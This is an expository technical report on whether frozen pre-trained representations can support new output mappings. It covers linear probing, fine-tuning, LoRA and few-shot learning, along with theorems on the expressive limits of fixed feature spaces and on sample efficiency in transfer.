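# Can a frozen pre-trained representation learn new output mappings?

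## Frozen representations, readouts and new output mappings

Transfer learning means reusing what a machine-learning model learned on one task to help with another. In a common form, a developer takes a neural network already trained on a large dataset (a pre-trained network) and adapts it to a new task using much less data. The network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation, embedding or features. A final component then turns the vector into an answer.

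Developers often freeze the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the final component for each new task. This takes little computation, and one stored network can serve many tasks. Whether this works for a particular task depends on what information the frozen vectors contain and what the final component can compute from them.

### Encoder and readout

The part of the network that computes the representation is the encoder, written φ. The predictor on top of it is the readout, or head. In the simplest case the readout is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

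f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

For a yes-or-no task, a positive score means yes. With more classes, each class has its own weights, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. A task's output mapping is the rule that assigns the right output to each input. Learning a new output mapping means finding a readout, and changing the encoder if necessary, so that f agrees with the new rule.

Pre-training on a labelled task usually produces an encoder and a head together. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) study what happens when someone removes the head and fits a new rule on the encoder. They point out that low error on the original task is a property of the encoder and head combined, so it does not show which other rules a new head could recover from the encoder's vectors.

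*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) defines two standard methods, linear probing and fine-tuning, in terms of the encoder's weights θ and their pre-trained values θ₀. Linear probing holds θ = θ₀ and picks the linear head that minimises a loss on the new task's examples. Fine-tuning starts from θ₀ and runs gradient descent on the encoder and the head together. Linear probing therefore leaves a photograph's vector unchanged, while fine-tuning can change it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes linear probing as the least resource-intensive form of transfer and as limited in what it can express.

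Other methods train far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning but still change the representation. The best known is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. For a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ they learn an addition in the form of a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the adapted network begins as an exact copy of the original. B and A have far fewer entries than a full matrix because of their shape. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the reported width of the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With an inner dimension of two, B and A together have 49,152.

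Calling a LoRA-adapted encoder "frozen" can mislead. Hu and colleagues freeze W₀, but the layer computes with W₀ + BA, which a developer can store as one ordinary matrix. The encoder therefore produces new vectors, so this report groups it with fine-tuned encoders. The same group includes encoders that use adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted among the frozen ones, or prefix tuning, which learns extra activations at the input.

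Conditioning changes the representation without any weight update for the new task. In *FiLM*, by Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), a second network takes side information, in this case a question about an image, and outputs two numbers, γ and β, for each feature F of the main network. The main network then replaces F with γF + β, so the same image produces different internal features for different questions. *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification* (2019) uses the same scaling and shifting, but computes γ and β from the labelled images of a new task. The second network learns to do this from many earlier tasks.

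### The few-shot episode

Much of the research on new tasks uses a standard small test called the few-shot episode. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the N-way, k-shot task. The model receives k labelled examples from each of N classes absent from its training, and must then sort new, unlabelled examples into those classes. Random guessing gets 1/N of them right on average.

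*Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (Rahman, Rohan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design with a frozen encoder. The labelled examples form the support set and the unlabelled ones the query set. In the paper's protocol, a 5-way, 1-shot episode has five support images and 75 queries. The method is transductive, meaning that it processes all the queries in an episode jointly, which gives it some information about the task beyond the five labels. An inductive method handles each query separately.

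Five examples are very few for fitting weights by gradient descent, so many few-shot methods compute the readout directly. One simple choice is to average the support vectors of each class and assign a query to the nearest average. This may not look like a linear readout, but it is one, as *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) notes for squared Euclidean distance. Write z for the query's vector and m for a class average. Then

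‖z − m‖² = ‖z‖² − 2m·z + ‖m‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a constant, so this readout has the same limits as any other linear readout.

### Four objects

A toy example shows how a frozen encoder can succeed or fail. It has four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The encoder gives each object two coordinates, c for colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and s for shape (1 for square, 0 for circle). In the original task, red objects were called "dax" and blue objects were called "wug".

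| Object | c | s | Original name | Names swapped | "Red square or blue circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | dax | wug | yes |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | dax | wug | no |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | wug | dax | no |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | wug | dax | yes |

The original head can be c − ½, where a positive score means "dax". Swapping the names makes every old answer wrong, but changing the head to ½ − c easily fixes this without changing the encoder. A rule about shape alone would be just as easy to implement, with the head s − ½, even though the original task did not require shape.

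A linear readout cannot learn the rule "red square or blue circle", however much data or training it gets. Its score is w₁c + w₂s + b, where c is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and s is 1 for square and 0 for circle. The red square and blue circle must have positive scores, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The red circle and blue square must have negative scores, so w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first sum, so no weights can satisfy the rule.

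All four vectors are different, though, so a small nonlinear readout can separate them correctly. One hidden unit switches on when c + s exceeds 1.5, which happens only for the red square. Another switches on when c + s is below 0.5, which happens only for the blue circle. The output is yes if either unit is on.

Another fix is to give the linear readout a third coordinate, the product cs. The score ½ − c − s + 2cs is then positive for exactly the right two objects. Fleuret's *Linear separability and feature design* uses the same product to solve XOR, the textbook problem of this type, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the neuroscience paper *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of a reward depends on an XOR of two cues. A linear decoder can read that direction from cells that respond to the right combination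 of cues, but not from cells that each respond to a single cue. The linear readout's failure therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the readout.

Suppose the encoder had kept only colour, so that φ(x) = c. The red square and the red circle both become the number 1. The new rule requires yes for one and no for the other, but any readout, linear or not and however large, gives a single answer for the input 1. The blue objects have the same problem, so every readout gets exactly two of the four objects right. Meng and colleagues prove more generally that some deterministic readout can reproduce a rule exactly unless two inputs share a vector and need different outputs.

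This colour-only encoder makes no errors on the original task and also handles the swapped names, so accuracy on "dax" and "wug" cannot distinguish it from the encoder that kept shape. The original task did not reward keeping shape, so whether the encoder kept it depends on the rest of its training. *What Must Survive?* (2026) treats this as a problem of compressing before the exact task is known, in which the encoding must preserve every distinction that could matter to any task still possible.

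### What the evidence has to settle

Judging by the toy case, the first question when a frozen encoder fails on a new rule is whether its vectors contain the needed distinction. If they don't, the encoder has to change, or the predictor needs some other access to the input. If they do, the next question is whether the permitted readout can use it. On the rule "red square or blue circle", a linear probe gets at most three of the four objects right if the encoder kept shape, and at most two if the encoder lost it. An imperfect score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the distinction is missing. A nonlinear readout on the same vectors is a better test, because it can get all four right only if the vectors contain shape.

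Even if a readout can express the rule, training may not find it from a few examples. There are 16 ways to label four objects yes or no, and a linear readout on c and s can express 14 of them. Suppose the support set has two examples, a red square marked yes and a blue circle marked no. "Red things", "square things", "only red squares" and "everything except blue circles" all fit, and all four are linear. Choosing among them requires something beyond the examples, such as a preference built into the training method or a representation that makes the likely rules easier to learn.

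More expressive coordinates do not solve this, and can make it worse. If each object has its own coordinate, so that the red square is (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, a linear readout can express all 16 rules. But the vectors no longer encode that the two red objects share a color, so a label for one carries no information about the other.

In real networks, the presence of a feature is also a matter of degree. An encoder might output shape at a thousandth of the scale of colour. A readout with a large enough weight can recover shape in principle, but may fail in practice when the vectors are noisy and there are only five examples.

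### Three kinds of novelty

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers use this term and "new task" for very different situations, so it matters which part is new in each.

- **New inputs.** The rule stays the same but the inputs look different: the red square must still get the name "dax" when the photograph was taken at dusk. Kumar and colleagues define their OOD tests this way, with training examples from one distribution and test examples from another. The worry is whether the encoder still computes c and s correctly in poor light.
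- **New classes.** The model has to sort things into categories absent from its training, such as triangles and hexagons. This is the few-shot episode of Vinyals and colleagues. The inputs are usually new as well, but the type of question (what kind of thing is this?) is familiar. Success depends on whether features that separated the old classes also separate the new ones.
- **A new rule on old inputs.** The four objects are the same as ever, and only the right answers have changed. The encoder's accuracy on strange inputs does not come into it. What counts is whether it kept distinctions that its original task may never have needed, in a form the readout can use.

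A result about one kind of generalisation is weak evidence about another. An encoder could recognise colours well in any light but encode nothing about shape. Another could preserve every detail of familiar objects but produce useless representations of them at dusk.

### Frozen weights and static embeddings

A static embedding is the same for a given input whatever the task or context. The simplest example is a table with one vector per word, where "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. Freezing a network's weights does not make its embeddings static. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the vector computed at the word "bank" depends on the words the network has processed along with it, so the vector changes with the sentence even though the weights stay fixed.

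A representation φ(x) depends only on the input x, while φ(x, C) also depends on the context C. Vinyals and colleagues used a version of the latter in their few-shot system, where "full context embeddings" g(x, S) can give the same image a different vector when the other images in the support set S change. Language models extend this approach through in-context learning, in which the prompt includes examples of a new task.

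*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a frozen transformer is still a single function, which maps every context to a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). A different task can change the output only by changing the context. The argument about the red square and the red circle therefore still holds, but it applies to object and context together. If the network computes the same vector for both objects in a given context, no readout can separate them in that context, though one might in another context.

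Conditioning cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has already discarded. If a FiLM layer is placed on top of the colour-only encoder, with γ and β computed from the new task's examples, both red objects enter the layer as 1 and leave it as γ + β. The embedding now varies with the task but still doesn't distinguish the two objects. Lower in the network, where the activations for squares and circles still differ, the same scaling could stop the later layers from discarding shape.

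Linear probing of an image classifier usually combines frozen weights, a static embedding and a weak readout, and any of the three could cause a poor score. Other setups change only some of them. A two-layer readout on the same image vectors changes only the readout. A linear readout on a frozen language model, with the task's examples in the prompt, keeps the weights frozen and the readout weak but uses vectors that vary with context. Fine-tuning with a linear head changes the weights, and therefore the embedding, but keeps the readout linear.

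## Proofs of what a fixed feature space can and cannot express

A frozen encoder can fail on "red square or blue circle" because it discarded shape, or because a linear readout cannot combine colour and shape as the task requires. General theorems cover both failures. The theorems on discarded information hold for every readout, while those on dimension concern only linear readouts but apply even to an encoder that has discarded nothing.

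### Lost distinctions

Which distinctions an encoder must keep depends on the tasks that come later, so Meng and colleagues start with a finite family H of future rules. Each rule gives every input exactly one right output. Two inputs count as equivalent if no rule in the family separates them:

x ~ x′ when h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H

This sorts the inputs into groups, and the "task-relevant state" of an input, s\*(x), is the group it belongs to. If the only future task is naming each object dax or wug, the four objects form two groups, the red ones and the blue ones. Adding a rule about shape splits them into four groups of one.

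Knowing an input's group is enough to apply any rule in H, because each rule gives the same output to every member of a group. No coarser summary is enough. Suppose every rule in H can be computed from a summary s(x). If s(x) = s(x′), then every rule gives x and x′ the same output, so they are in the same group. s(x) therefore determines the group, so s makes every distinction that s\* makes, and perhaps more.

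Adding rules to a family never makes the required state coarser, and it may not make it finer. If H₂ contains every rule in H₁, then two inputs that agree on all of H₂ also agree on all of H₁, so each H₂ group lies inside an H₁ group. If the family already contains colour and shape, adding the rule "red square or blue circle" leaves the same four groups. But each new yes-or-no rule can also double the number of groups, so ten rules may require as many as 1,024.

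As the colour-only encoder showed, no readout can be correct on two inputs that share a vector but need different outputs. Meng and colleagues extend this to the whole family, showing that unrestricted readouts can reproduce every rule in H if and only if the vector determines the group.

One bad pair of inputs may matter very little if those inputs almost never occur. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any readout could reach, takes this into account. Write S for the vector of a random input and Y for its correct output. Then

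B = E[1 − max_y Pr(Y = y | S)]

A readout makes the fewest errors when it maps each vector to the most common correct output among the inputs that share that vector. B is the share of all inputs that this readout still gets wrong. Layers added on top of S cannot lower B, since S is their only input.

For the colour-only encoder and the rule "red square or blue circle", B is 0.5 if all four objects are equally common. If 90% of the objects of each colour are squares, a readout that outputs yes for red and no for blue is wrong only 10% of the time, so B is 0.1. The encoder discards shape in both cases. A low error rate can therefore result from a favourable mix of inputs, and it can rise to 50% when the mix changes, even though the encoder, readout and rule stay the same.

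Trained encoders output hundreds of real numbers, so two different photographs rarely get exactly the same vector. They are more likely to get nearly the same vector, for example when the photographs differ only in shape and the encoder represents shape at a tiny scale. If two vectors a distance δ apart need the outputs +1 and −1, the readout's slope must reach at least 2/δ somewhere between them, and it amplifies noise in that direction by the same factor.

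A related problem arises when a coordinate's meaning varies between inputs. Suppose the colour coordinate is 1 for red in some photographs and 1 for blue in others, and nothing in the vector indicates which convention applies. Then (1, 1) and (0, 1) can each represent either a red square or a blue square. Someone who knew the convention for each photograph could undo the swap, but a single shared readout cannot recover the colour. Meng and colleagues, who also induce this failure experimentally, extend their condition for exact readout to this case by including every vector that could represent each input. Swapping the convention for all photographs at once does no harm, because a new readout can reverse the swap.

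### A limit from dimension

The functions that a linear readout on r features can produce form a linear space W with at most r dimensions. Training the readout picks one function from W, and only changing the encoder can change W. The question is how many different rules can lie close to one such space.

To measure how close two functions are, we use the inner product ⟨f, g⟩, which is the average of f(x)g(x) over random inputs. The squared distance between a prediction and a target is then the mean squared error. A rule with outputs +1 and −1 has length 1, and two such rules are orthogonal (their inner product is zero) when they agree on exactly half of the inputs. A set of mutually orthogonal functions of length 1 is orthonormal.

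Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, proves a bound that takes a simple form for N orthonormal targets h₁, …, h_N. If someone fixes W first and then fits the best possible linear readout to each target, the mean squared error, averaged over the targets, satisfies

average error ≥ 1 − r/N

The proof needs only projections:

1. Choose an orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_r for W. The best approximation to h_i within W is its projection onto W. By Pythagoras, the squared error that remains is 1 − Σ_k ⟨u_k, h_i⟩².
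2. Average this over the N targets. The result is 1 − (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k ⟨u_k, h_i⟩².
3. Swap the order of the sums and look at one basis function u_k. It has length 1, and the h_i are orthogonal directions, so the squares of its components along them add up to at most 1. This is Bessel's inequality.
4. There are r basis functions, so the double sum is at most r, and the average error is at least 1 − r/N.

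Each dimension of the feature space thus provides at most one unit of fit, which can go entirely to one target or be divided among many.

The four objects give a small example of the theorem. Let red be +1 and blue −1, and let square be +1 and circle −1. The constant function 1, colour, shape, and the product of colour and shape are then orthonormal. The product is +1 for the red square and the blue circle, so it is the rule that the linear readout could not fit. A readout with a constant term can express the first three functions, so r = 3 and N = 4, and the bound is 1/4. The errors on the four functions are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average to exactly 1/4.

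An encoder that keeps less information can do better than one that keeps more. Meng and colleagues compare two encoders for a pair of random bits when the task is to compute their XOR. One encoder outputs both bits. The other outputs only the XOR, so attempts to recover the original pair from it fail half the time. A linear readout with a threshold solves the task perfectly on the second encoder but has an error rate of at least 1/4 on the first.

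### Parities of three bits

Larger examples usually use parities. With bits coded as +1 and −1, a parity is the product of a chosen subset of the bits, so it is +1 if the subset contains an even number of −1s and −1 if it contains an odd number. Over uniformly random bits, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, which makes them orthonormal.

There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three bits out of 20. Suppose the encoder has 768 output features, a common width for pre-trained networks. Whatever those features are, linear readouts on them leave an average squared error of at least

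1 − 768/1,140 = 0.326

For comparison, always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The readout's constant term doesn't lower this error, because each of these parities averages to zero. The table shows how the bound depends on the size of the family.

| Targets on 20 random bits | Number of targets | Least average error, 20 features | Least average error, 768 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities of 2 bits | 190 | 0.895 | 0 |
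| Parities of 3 bits | 1,140 | 0.982 | 0.326 |
| Parities of 4 bits | 4,845 | 0.996 | 0.841 |
| All parities | 1,048,576 | 0.99998 | 0.9993 |

The bound is reached when the 768 features are 768 of the three-bit parities. The readout then has an error of 0 on those parities and 1 on each of the other 372, so the average error is 0.326.

Any single target is easy for a linear readout if the features are chosen for it. For the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, the single feature x₁x₂x₃ is enough. The difficulty comes from having to choose the features before knowing which of the 1,140 rules will come up. Hsu's bound also holds when W is random, with r as its expected dimension, so drawing the features at random does not avoid it.

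### Earlier versions of the argument

Hsu credits the basic argument to earlier work, in particular Barron's 1993 paper, *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. Barron's lemma is the case N = 2r, where at least one of any 2r orthonormal functions must be at a squared distance of at least 1/2 from any given r-dimensional space. The proof averages squared projections in the same way.

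Barron used the lemma to compare fixed features with features fitted to the target. The targets were functions of d variables with a limit on how strongly they oscillate, measured through their Fourier transform. A network with one hidden layer of n units and all weights adjustable achieves a squared error of order 1/n. With n fixed features and a linear readout, the worst-case error cannot fall faster than order (1/n)^(2/d), whatever the features are. For d = 20 this bound is of order n^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many features, compared with twice as many units for the adjustable network.

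The gap arises because, in high dimensions, exponentially many mutually orthogonal cosine waves oscillate at the same rate in different directions. A fixed set of features must be chosen in advance to cover all of them, while a network can adjust its few units to match the waves in the actual target. Barron compared only what the two kinds of predictor can represent. In 1993, no known algorithm had been proven to find the good network weights in a reasonable time.

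Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, reach the same inequality through the rank of a matrix. They write the targets as the rows of a matrix with one column per input, each column scaled by the square root of that input's probability. For N orthonormal targets, all N singular values equal 1. The predictions of linear readouts on r features, scaled the same way, form a matrix of rank at most r, so their total squared error is at least N − r. Dividing by N gives an average squared error of at least 1 − r/N per target.

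Their version also handles targets that overlap. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the table of inner products between targets. With squared error measured as above, without the factor of one half in their definition, the average error is at least

λ(1 − r/N)

The limit on fixed features does not depend on the targets being perfectly orthogonal, as parities are. If each pair of the 1,140 targets had an inner product of 0.1, then λ would be 0.9, and 768 features would still leave an average error of at least 0.294. Hsu's theorem also has a form for overlapping targets, but it sums the squared overlaps of all pairs, and in this example it gives no information with ten or more features.

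### Wide encoders and few examples

A very wide encoder avoids the limit on dimension. With 1,140 features or more, a linear readout can express every three-bit parity of 20 bits. Learning the right parity from examples is a separate problem, and the same inequality applies to it.

Suppose a developer trains the readout with the usual penalty on squared weights, or by gradient descent from zero. The resulting weight vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of the n training examples. Everything the readout could have learned from those examples therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The training inputs determine this space before any labels arrive, so n can take the place of r in the theorem. Kernel methods, which use the inner products of feature vectors in place of the vectors themselves, work the same way. Hsu concludes that to guarantee a mean squared error of ε on every target,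 such a method needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)N

Reaching an error of 0.1 on the 1,140 parities therefore requires at least 1,026 examples, even if the encoder has a million features. With 100 examples, the average error is at least 0.912.

A learner that searches for the rule directly needs far fewer examples. It can list all 1,140 parities and cross out those that disagree with the data. A wrong parity agrees with the true one on half of all inputs, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all of 20 random examples. The chance that any of the 1,139 wrong parities matches all 20 is about 0.1%.

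The frozen features only partly explain this gap. Kamath and colleagues point out that a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which favours readouts that use only a few features, can be much more powerful than one on their squares. With this penalty, a linear readout can learn as well as the direct search, provided the encoder already has one feature for every rule in the family. This improvement comes from changing the training method, with the same encoder and form of readout.

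Choosing the training inputs before seeing their labels does not help a kernel method either, because the feature space still does not depend on the target. It does help some other learners. Hsu cites an algorithm that learns parities of k out of d bits from chosen inputs, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially in k and log d.

### How far the dimension bound reaches

The bound requires W to be fixed before the learner has any information about the target. Fine-tuning violates this condition because it uses the new labels to change the features. A frozen language model with the task's labelled examples in its prompt also violates it, because its vectors, and so W, can change with those labels. The theorem therefore covers static embeddings with a linear readout, but not every system with frozen weights. Search systems that compare two frozen vectors by their inner product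 face related limits.

The targets also have to vary in many independent directions. For any known family of N targets, the best r features leave an average error equal to the sum of the N − r smallest eigenvalues of the table of inner products between targets, divided by N. For parities, all the eigenvalues are 1. If 1,140 tasks were weighted sums of the same 50 functions, only 50 eigenvalues would be above zero, and 50 features would fit every task exactly.

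Kamath and colleagues prove that some infinite families of rules need only a modest number of features. Their construction picks a finite list of rules such that every rule in the family matches some listed rule on all but at most a share ε of the inputs. Each listed rule becomes a feature, and the readout only has to select the right one. The necessary length of the list depends on ε and on the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, but not on the number of input variables. The length grows exponentially with the VC dimension, so the number of features stays modest only for rather narrow families.

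The rules people want from image or text encoders probably overlap a great deal, since many depend on the same objects, topics and attributes. This would make them much easier than parities to express with a fixed set of features. But ordinary-looking functions can also form a wide family. Kamath and colleagues consider a single artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces negative results with zero. For Gaussian inputs, a linear readout can approximate every such neuron with weights up to a polynomial size only if the number of fixed features grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These proofs don't determine how wide the family of practical tasks is, so that has to be measured in experiments.

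A classifier is correct whenever its output has the right sign, so a readout that outputs 0.43 times the correct answer on every input classifies everything correctly, even though its squared error is about 0.325. The squared error of 0.326 for three-bit parities is therefore not a 32.6% error rate, and it does not rule out good classification.

Strong lower bounds on the number of features are much harder to prove for classification error than for squared error. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for the family of n rules that each copy one of n input bits, the number of features must grow in proportion to n at any fixed error rate below one half. For all parities of n bits, they have no bound comparable to the exponential one for squared error. They show that a bound growing faster than every polynomial, for any explicitly described family, would also settle a long-standing question about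 the size of two-layer threshold circuits, for which the best lower bound in 2020 was only about n^1.5. The lack of a stronger bound reflects the difficulty of the proof and is not evidence that a few features would be enough.

### Nonlinear readouts and what they cost

A nonlinear readout can escape the dimension bound if the frozen vectors still contain all the necessary information. Suppose the encoder simply passes on the 20 bits. A linear readout on these 20 features has a squared error of 1 on every three-bit parity. Now let t be the sum of the three relevant bits, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function

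[t + 3]₊ − 2[t + 1]₊ + 2[t − 1]₊ − 1

takes the values −1, 1, −1 and 1 in turn, which is the parity. Three hidden units are therefore enough for any of the 1,140 rules, with the encoder still frozen. The hidden units compute new features, and training chooses them after it sees the labels. In effect the adaptation has moved from the encoder to the readout.

Fitting those units takes data. Barron gives an error bound for a network with n hidden units trained on N examples, up to a constant factor, as

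C²/n + (nd/N) log N

Here d is the number of inputs, which for a readout is the width of the embedding, and C measures how strongly the target oscillates. The first term is the error of the best network with n units, and the second is the error from estimating about nd weights from data. With 100 hidden units on 768-dimensional vectors, nd is 76,800, while a 5-way, 1-shot episode has only five labelled images. With the best choice of n, Barron's bound in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* is of order C√((d/N) log N), so halving the bound takes roughly four times as many examples.

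Some families of rules are hard to learn by training even when a small network could represent every rule in them. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) discusses the family of all parities of n bits. A two-layer network of polynomial size can represent each parity, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the family. Such an algorithm queries averages of functions of the input and label, each accurate to within a tolerance τ, and has no access to individual examples. Most standard learning methods have versions that work this way.

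Bessel's inequality explains the difficulty here too. For any average the algorithm queries, at most 1/τ² parities can shift it by more than the tolerance τ. There are about 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits. With τ = 0.001, each query can test at most a million of them, and for all the others the answer may be the same as if the labels were coin flips.

Malach and colleagues also prove more generally that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do slightly better than chance on a family if and only if a linear readout can do so using some fixed feature space of polynomial size. If no fixed feature space of that size lets a linear readout beat chance on a family, then training the encoder with such an algorithm will not help either. Training the encoder can help more on families where fixed features do slightly better than chance but accurate answers would require very many of them.

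The equivalence is about whole families of functions, since an algorithm that always outputs the same function trivially "learns" that one function. It doesn't cover methods that use individual examples. Without label noise, each example of a parity gives a linear equation whose unknowns are which bits belong to the subset, so Gaussian elimination finds the rule from little more than n examples. Stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time isn't covered either, and Malach and colleagues cite a proof that it can imitate any efficient learning algorithm on a suitably built network.

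## Theory of learning a new task from few examples

The dimension bound shows what a linear readout loses when it has only a few fixed features. But fewer features also mean fewer weights, so a small number of examples is enough to fit them. Theoretical work usually studies this in a setting where a developer learns an encoder from T source tasks, with m labelled examples each, and then has only n examples of a new task. The encoder turns a raw input of d numbers into k features, with k much smaller than d.

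### Fewer weights to estimate

Suppose the output of the new task is a weighted sum of p known quantities plus random noise with variance σ². Least squares picks the p weights that bring the predictions closest to the n observed outputs. The list of n predictions can then move in p independent directions, and in each of them it follows the noise as well as the signal. The noise adds σ² per direction on average, so the error from fitting noise is pσ² in total, or

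σ²p/n

per example. On new inputs the error is about the same once n is well above p.

A developer who fits the raw inputs has p = d, while one who already has the right features has p = k. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 examples with the raw inputs and 100 with the features.

The developer also has to learn the features, though. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse linear encoders, which multiply the input by a matrix with dk entries. Source training fits this matrix together with a separate readout for each source task. The developer then freezes the matrix and fits a readout to the new task. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error on the new task is at most

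σ²(dk/(mT) + k/n)

The term dk/(mT) is the error from learning the matrix, and all mT source examples help to reduce it. In the example above, with 100 source tasks of 10,000 examples each, it adds only 0.01 to the 0.1 from the readout.

Pooling the source examples like this requires some connection between the tasks. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, who assumed only that the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution. Under that assumption alone, the error from learning the encoder may shrink only as the number of tasks grows, however many examples each task has. This is because a few random tasks can all lack something that the new task needs.

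### What the source tasks have to cover

Du and colleagues therefore replace the assumption of randomly drawn tasks with two conditions on the tasks themselves. First, a linear readout from one shared encoder must be able to give the correct expected output on every task, including the new one. Second, the source tasks must be diverse. Each task's true readout is a vector of k weights, and these vectors must cover all k directions about equally. If every source task depends only on colour, the vectors all lie along the colour axis, and the encoder can discard shape without doing worse on any source task.

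The source inputs must also have at least c times as much variance as the new task's inputs in every direction. The part of the error bound due to learning the encoder grows in proportion to 1/c. The proof requires at least 2k source tasks and well over d examples of each.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea of diversity to other losses and to nonlinear encoders and readouts, for tasks that share one distribution of inputs. They compare a candidate encoder with the true one, allowing the best readout on each. The source gap is the candidate's extra error, averaged over the source tasks. The new-task gap is its extra error on the worst new task in some family. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every candidate encoder satisfies

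new-task gap ≤ (source gap)/ν + ε

If ν is large and ε is small, an encoder that does well on the source tasks must also do well on the new ones. The colour-only encoder has a source gap of zero on colour tasks and a large new-task gap on shape tasks, so those source tasks satisfy the condition only if ε is large.

Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the error on the new task is at most the new-task gap plus terms that shrink as n grows. The gap is defined as the error that the best readout still makes on the worst task, so more examples cannot remove it while the encoder stays fixed. When the gap is negligible, the bound for logistic regression is of order √(k/n), compared with √(d/n) for learning from the raw inputs, so reaching the same error takes d/k times fewer examples, as before.

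This saving does not require a narrow encoder. Du and colleagues also analyse encoders with as many features as there are source tasks, using penalties or limits that keep the weights small. Suppose the encoder multiplies feature i by a number bᵢ. To give that feature an influence vᵢ on the output, the readout needs the weight vᵢ/bᵢ. This weight is large when bᵢ is small, and the penalties or limits discourage large weights. Source training makes bᵢ large for the features that the source tasks used, so the new readout relies mostly on those. This helps if the new task resembles the source tasks and hurts if it depends on a feature that they did not use.

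### Source tasks that only partly agree

In *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) model each task as having a shared part and a small correction of its own, so they don't assume that one encoder fits every task exactly. They construct a family of tasks for which training one encoder on all the source tasks does not help with learning the shared part.

The inputs are Gaussian. The last k coordinates have variance 1, and the other d − k have a small variance ε. Each task's output is θ·x plus noise, where

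θ = Bw/√(2ε) + δ

The matrix B is the same for all tasks. Its k columns are orthogonal unit vectors that are nonzero only in the low-variance coordinates. Each task has its own unit vectors w and δ, and δ is nonzero only in the high-variance coordinates. A developer who knew B would have to estimate only the 2k numbers in w and δ.

The shared part of θ multiplies inputs of variance ε, so it contributes ε/(2ε) = 1/2 to the variance of the output, while the other part, the correction δ, contributes 1.

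When k = 1, the encoder can output only one feature. Every task's output is then plus or minus one shared combination of the low-variance coordinates, plus or minus the last coordinate, plus noise. An encoder that keeps the last coordinate leaves an error of 1/2 on every source task, while one that keeps the shared combination leaves an error of 1. Source training minimises the error, so it keeps the last coordinate. Chua and colleagues prove that, for any k, an encoder trained with unlimited source tasks and data keeps exactly the k high-variance coordinates.

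Those coordinates are the same whatever B is, so the encoder contains no information about B. A developer with a new task must use the new examples alone to find the shared part among the d − k low-variance coordinates. In the worst case, any procedure that starts from this encoder has error at least of order σ²d/n. Ordinary least squares achieves this rate without any source tasks.

The remedy is to let the encoder change slightly for each source task. Source training then looks for a matrix B₀ that every task can use as B₀ + Δₜ, with a penalty on the size of Δₜ. This reverses the preference in source training because the penalty depends on the length of the weights, not on their effect on the output. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = k/d, the shared part of θ has length 7.1 and the correction δ has length 1. Treating δ as the change therefore gives a much smaller penalty than treating the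 shared part as the change, so B₀ ends up close to the shared B.

On the new task the developer again allows a small change. For fixed k, n proportional to d and enough source data, the error is at most of order

min(σ/√n, σ²d/n)

The rate σ/√n is possible because the error in estimating a short correction depends on the total variance of the inputs, not on the number of dimensions. The total variance is ε(d − k) + k, which is less than 2k however large d is. With σ = 1 and constants ignored, 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions give an error of 0.01 at the rate σ/√n and 0.1 at the rate d/n. With a million examples in 100,000 dimensions, the errors are 0.001 and 0.1.

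Chua and colleagues checked this in simulations with k = 2, 1,000 source tasks and 10d examples per task. Training one encoder for all tasks failed to find the shared subspace, while allowing small changes to the encoder for each task recovered it and gave a much lower error on the worst new task. They also proved a similar gap between the two methods for a simplified model of a ReLU network, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero.

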